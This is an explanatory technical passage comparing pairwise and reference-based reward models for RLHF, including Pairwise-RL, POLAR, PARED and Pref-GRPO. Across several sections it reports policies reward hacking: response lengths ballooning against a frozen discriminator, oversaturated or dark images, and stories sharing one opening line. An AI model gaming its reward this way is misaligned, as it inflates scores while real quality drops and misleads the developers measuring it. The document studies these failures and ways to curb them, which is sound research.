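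Most of this advantage disappears when the policy trains against one fixed reference response per prompt, because each response then has a single score again. With E as the reference, D earns a reward of 0.7, E earns 0.5 and F earns 0.3, so training favours D. Training favours E if the reference is F, and F if the reference is D. The choice of reference decides the outcome, even though people have no overall favourite. Averaging over all three references gives every response a reward of 0.5. In practice, the main reasons to have the model read both responses together are more accurate judgements and better policies, rather than its ability to represent cycles.

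### A yes/no question as the reward

Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance introduced Pairwise-RL in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025). Their reward model is a language model that reads a question and two responses, then answers "yes" or "no" to say whether one response is better than the other. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it keeps the language model's original last layer and uses the probability of "yes", so judging stays close to the task the model learned in pre-training. The team trained it on 261,760 human comparisons.

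Language models often favour a response because of its position in the input. To reduce this position bias, the team included every comparison in both orders in the same training batch and added a penalty for inconsistent answers. Let p₁ be the probability of "yes" when the question is whether the policy's response y is better than the reference, and p₂ the probability of "no" when the question is whether the reference is better than y. A consistent model would give p₁ = p₂. The penalty and the reward are

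- position penalty = 0.1 · (p₁ − p₂)²
- reward = (p₁ + p₂) / 2.

If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the reward is 0.7 and the penalty in reward-model training is 0.004. If the two responses are identical, both orders produce the same input, so a model that answers "yes" with probability 0.58 answers "no" with probability 0.42, and the reward is exactly 0.5. Averaging cancels a constant preference for one position or for the word "yes". It doesn't cancel a preference for longer responses, because the same response is longer in both orders.

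The joint model picked the preferred response in 69.5% of test comparisons similar to its training data, against 65.8% for an ordinary reward model. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 74.4% against 70.9%, and on RewardBench the two models were about equal. The order of the two responses still affected the joint model's accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, which was 74.4% in one order and 70.5% in the other. Averaging over both orders only matched the accuracy of the better order.

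PPO maximises this reward minus the usual KL penalty. Xu and colleagues call the reference response the "ground truth", but it is the sample that an ordinary reward model ranks highest among several from the SFT model, so it can contain mistakes. The reward levels off for responses scored far above the reference, as PAR's reward does.

### What the critic should see

PPO's critic has to predict the reward before the response is complete, and in Pairwise-RL the reward depends on a reference that is not shown to the policy. A partial response that would probably beat a weak reference may have little chance against a strong one.

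If the critic is also given the reference, it has the information it needs. Xu and colleagues worry that it then evaluates a different situation from the policy's, since the policy doesn't see the reference. The best next word given the reference may be one that the policy would almost never choose.

A critic that doesn't read the reference has the same input as the policy, but it can't predict the reward accurately. For this version, the team trained an additional reward model that scores each response separately, so that the difference between two scores approximates the joint model's judgement. They then used those scores to train the critic.

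In tests on a smaller model, the critic that read the reference led to better policies in five of six areas, including reasoning (39.5 against 36.8) and coding (18.9 against 15.8). Instruction following was slightly worse, at 38.0 against 38.4. The team attributes this to the imitation step, because separate scores can't fully reproduce judgements made with both texts in view.

The theory of baselines also suggests that the worry about the better-informed critic is overstated. The reference is fixed before the policy starts writing, so the critic can use it without depending on the policy's next choice, and subtracting the critic's prediction leaves the average update unchanged. An inaccurate critic does bias the update, because the team set PPO's λ to 0.95, which partly replaces the final reward with the critic's predictions. A critic that predicts better because it has access to the reference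 should therefore bias the update less.

### Results and the claim about large KL divergence

On an in-house model with 70 billion parameters, Pairwise-RL raised the overall score on ByteDance's internal tests from 50.9 with ordinary PPO to 52.3. Scores rose on long-text tasks (70.6 to 73.1) and reasoning (48.7 to 51.1) but fell slightly on science and mathematics (59.2 to 58.8). On public benchmarks, Pairwise-RL scored higher than PPO on six of eight. The largest gains were on KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules (50.2 to 54.2), and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (52.1 to 55.1). The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 47.4 to 45.9.

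Many of these benchmarks have checkable answers, so the gains don't depend on a judge that shares the reward model's biases. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint reading, because Pairwise-RL also bounds the reward, uses a reference and gives the critic more information. Applying PAR to the ordinary reward model would have shown how much joint reading adds.

Xu and colleagues also claim that their reward model is robust enough to train the policy to a relatively large KL divergence without reward hacking, so they set β to only 0.001. They support this claim with the final benchmark scores and attribute the gains in reasoning to reduced hacking. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they don't plot reward against independently measured quality, so the point at which quality would start to fall is unknown.

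As with PAR, the bounded reward offers little protection at such a small β. The team's mathematical argument shows only that smaller advantages lower an upper bound on how far the policy moves in one update. That bound doesn't limit how far the policy moves over a whole run.

The comparison with PPO may also exaggerate the difference. Both methods appear to use the same β, so if the ordinary reward model's scores had a wider range, the KL penalty restrained the PPO baseline less.

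### Joint reading and reward hacking

*Echo-N1* tested reward hacking more directly and found a short delay in hacking when WorldPM's reward used a reference. This delay is not evidence about the effect of reading two responses together, because WorldPM scores each response separately even when its scores are compared.

The same team trained a joint judge, a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before choosing between the policy's response and the reference. On the team's test set, it chose correctly 93.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for WorldPM. On responses from an unfamiliar model, its accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 78.3% for WorldPM. These figures understate the joint judge's accuracy because it got credit only if it chose correctly with the two responses shown in both orders.

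The joint judge gave the better training signal, even though it appeared less accurate. The reward rose steadily, without the runaway response length seen with WorldPM. However, the joint judge's reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the run also included a separate reward for sounding human. Either could have restrained the policy, so the result doesn't show that joint reading alone prevented the hacking.

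### Rewarding closeness to a reference

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce POLAR in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. This reward model also reads a prompt, a reference and a candidate response together, but it learns to measure how similar the candidate is to the reference before it learns anything about quality.

The idea starts from the result behind DPO. A reward determines how the best policy differs from the starting policy, so a model that can tell policies apart should be a good basis for a reward model. In pre-training, one language model continues a piece of text twice and another continues it once. One of the first model's continuations serves as the reference. POLAR learns to score the other above the continuation from the different model:

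loss = − average of log σ(r(x, reference, same model) − r(x, reference, different model)).

This needs no human labels, so the team was able to generate 3.6 trillion tokens of text with 184 language models and training checkpoints. Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter version took 912 GPUs 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours.

POLAR then learns from human rankings of three responses from one model. With the best response as the reference, it learns to score the middle response above the worst. Any offset that depends only on the prompt and reference cancels in both of POLAR's losses, so its raw scores can still include one. Pairwise-RL's win probability can't have such an offset, because two identical responses always give 0.5.

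In tests of preference accuracy, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR outperformed WorldPM, which is about ten times larger, by 5.8 percentage points on average. POLAR reached 81.0% on science and engineering questions, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. These tests also used the best-ranked response as the reference. The team tried giving the existing models the reference in their prompts, but had not trained them to use it.

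The team then trained four policies with PPO and measured their average score on 20 benchmarks. The supervised fine-tuning column lists scores for policies that imitated the same references POLAR used.

| Starting policy | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning on the references | PPO with WorldPM | PPO with POLAR (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | not reported | 49.6 | 56.3 |
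| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 54.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

WorldPM had no access to the references, so POLAR's lead over it comes partly from having extra information. But the references alone can't explain the gains, because imitating them directly hardly helped. Using them to score the policy's own attempts worked much better.

A further test on InternLM3 separates the effect of the reference from that of pre-training. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same human rankings without references, led to an average score of 59.7. Adding the reference raised it to 60.8, and adding POLAR's pre-training raised it to 63.2. With the 1.8-billion-parameter version, the scores were 57.6, 59.5 and 62.6. About a third of the gain came from the reference and the rest from pre-training. The team didn't try subtracting the ordinary model's score for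 the reference from its score for the response, so that third may not require reading the two together.

### When a good answer differs from the reference

Rewarding closeness to a reference can penalize good responses that differ from it. In pre-training, POLAR learns to score similarity regardless of quality, so if a weak model wrote the reference, it learns to score another response from that model above one from a much better model.

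Fine-tuning on human rankings doesn't fully correct this. The reference is always the best of the three responses, so fine-tuning never gives POLAR a candidate that is better than the reference. The preference tests have the same structure. If a reference solves a geometry problem with algebra, a correct proof from a diagram may look less like the reference than an algebraic attempt with a mistake in the last line.

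There is some evidence that POLAR measures more than surface similarity. In early tests, Dou and colleagues used references from other prompts that called for similar reasoning, and POLAR still scored correct responses higher. For open-ended requests, they suggest using several references per prompt. This would reduce the penalty for differing from any one reference, but the references would take more work to produce.

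A reward based only on closeness to the reference would be highest when the policy reproduces the reference, whereas a win probability keeps rising after the policy surpasses it. The closeness reward therefore leaves the policy less room to improve, but it is harder to game. For example, it should give long, ornate nonsense a low score because such text is unlike any sensible reference. This tradeoff makes most sense when the references are much better than the policy.

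### Refitting the comparison as the policy changes

Developers can also compare the policy's responses with a collection of good ones. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes a method called PARED, which trains a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes example responses from the policy's responses. PARED rewards a response by the logarithm of the probability that it is one of the examples. The discriminator reads one response at a time, so it isn't a joint reward model, but it learns by comparing two sets of responses.

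The discriminator receives only eight features of each response, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, so the developers can inspect what it rewards. Despite the paper's title, the 4,000 examples in the main experiments came from GPT-5.1, not people. Half were written for adults and half for children. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been fine-tuned to imitate these examples.

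When the team trained the discriminator once and then froze it, the policy exploited it. The discriminator had learned that longer responses were more likely to be examples. The average length of the policy's responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the examples averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored a randomly chosen example above a randomly chosen policy response only 7.6% of the time.

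Retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest responses during the run removed this shortcut, because the discriminator could no longer identify examples by their extra length. Average response length stayed near 650 tokens. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 79.0%.

| Features | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
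|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Refitting made a large difference only when the discriminator could use length. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, but a developer can do this only after identifying it as the shortcut. Refitting works without this knowledge because it responds to whichever listed feature the policy exploits, though it can't respond to faults that none of the features measure.

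The results also varied between models. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, the method raised the win rate from 50.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 61.8%, but training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings reached 75.9%. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that over-optimisation is still a risk and that the single automated judge may favour certain styles or lengths. The training signal also fades as the policy's outputs grow more like the examples. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) applies a similar adversarial approach to image generation, with reference images as the positive examples, and reports that this largely avoids reward hacking.

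### Comparing the policy's own outputs

A joint reward model needs no reference if it compares the policy's outputs with one another. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates eight images for each prompt, compares them in pairs and uses each image's share of wins as its reward for GRPO.

When trained on separate scores, the image generator exploited the reward models. Its scores kept rising while its pictures became oversaturated under one reward model and unnaturally dark under another. The pairwise version avoided both faults. It scored 69.5 on the team's own benchmark of how well images match their prompts, compared with 63.6 for the best version trained on separate scores. It also did better on three measures of image quality that were not used in training.

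The team's explanation is that similar images get nearly equal separate scores, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns trivial differences into large updates. But win shares don't solve this problem. Suppose four images score 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04. GRPO gives them weights of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a pairwise judge ranks them in the same order, their win shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the weights are the same. The pairwise judge therefore has to produce a better ranking to help. It was also a different model from the one that gave the separate scores, and it reasons before answering, so the gain may come from the change of model and not from the pairwise format.

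*UniCreative* (2026) favours pairwise judgements for creative writing, arguing that a score such as 8 out of 10 means little without a fixed reference. Its judge writes criteria for each prompt before comparing two texts.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) examined the effect of training a policy for longer against such judges. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, a judge picked one, and online DPO trained the policy on the choice. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, measured the quality of the stories throughout training. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories.

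Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with this larger judge on human-written stories more often than judges that answered immediately did. But the immediate judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, and five of the eight differences were clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. The larger judge also answers without reasoning, so it may favour policies trained by judges of the same kind. When another model judged 80 pairs of stories, it chose the policies trained by the immediate judges about half the time (42 pairs).

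The policies' Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins, also show over-optimisation. With a trained 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy reached at the same step with an untrained judge. More accurate judges did not always produce stronger policies, since a version of the reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy led to a stronger policy than a later version with 82.3%. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

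In one setting, when the policy reached its highest rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. Comparing two stories at a time makes this hard to correct. If both stories have the same opening, the opening can't affect which one wins, and a reader who sees only one pair can't know that the policy starts almost every story that way.

### Position, reference quality and cost

Judges tend to favour the first text they read. To counter this position bias, Raychev and colleagues judged each pair of stories in both orders and discarded pairs on which the verdicts cancelled out. During training, they had also given their reasoning judges a bonus for being right in both orders, but it had practically no effect. The bonus doubled the reward for every correct answer to a given input, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled the doubling. *Writing-RL* (2025) instead uses the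 bias to make a strong reference even harder to beat, by always putting the policy's text second. This requires fewer judgements than using both orders, but it makes the reward depend on the size of the judge's bias.

The quality of the reference matters in every method that uses one. Xu and colleagues varied how they picked the reference from samples of the SFT model and measured the trained policy's overall score:

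| Reference | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| One random sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better references helped up to a point. The decline after 30 samples is small and could be noise, but the team plausibly explains it by noting that an ordinary reward model chose the references. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set increasingly selects for that model's mistakes, as in the best-of-n experiments of Gao and colleagues. A single random sample did worse than the worst of five, which the team attributes to the random sample's uneven quality. The meaning of a reward of 0.6, for example, depends on how good the reference is.

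The same pattern appears in image generation. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) use the probability that a new image beats a reference image as the reward. Scores for matching the prompt were 83.6 with the two best of 16 images as references and 80.6 with the two worst. Judging against a reference instead of scoring images alone added 0.6 points for one image generator and 1.4 for another. They also claim that large reward models resist hacking, citing rewards that stayed varied late in training. This evidence is indirect, since a noisy reward model would also produce varied rewards.

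References can also be too good for the policy to learn from. *Echo-N1* took its references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, but chose responses rated 3 out of 5. It also dropped prompts on which the policy already did consistently well against the reference, because the policy had little left to learn from them. Human-written references don't pass on another model's habits, but they are expensive to collect for every training prompt.

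Joint reading also takes more computation. For eight responses to one prompt, an ordinary reward model reads eight inputs, and the developer can store the reference's score in advance. A joint model that judges each response against a reference in both orders reads 16 inputs, each containing two responses, because it must reread the reference each time. Comparing all eight responses with one another takes 28 pairs, or 56 inputs in both orders, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. A judge that writes out its reasoning must also generate text for every comparison.
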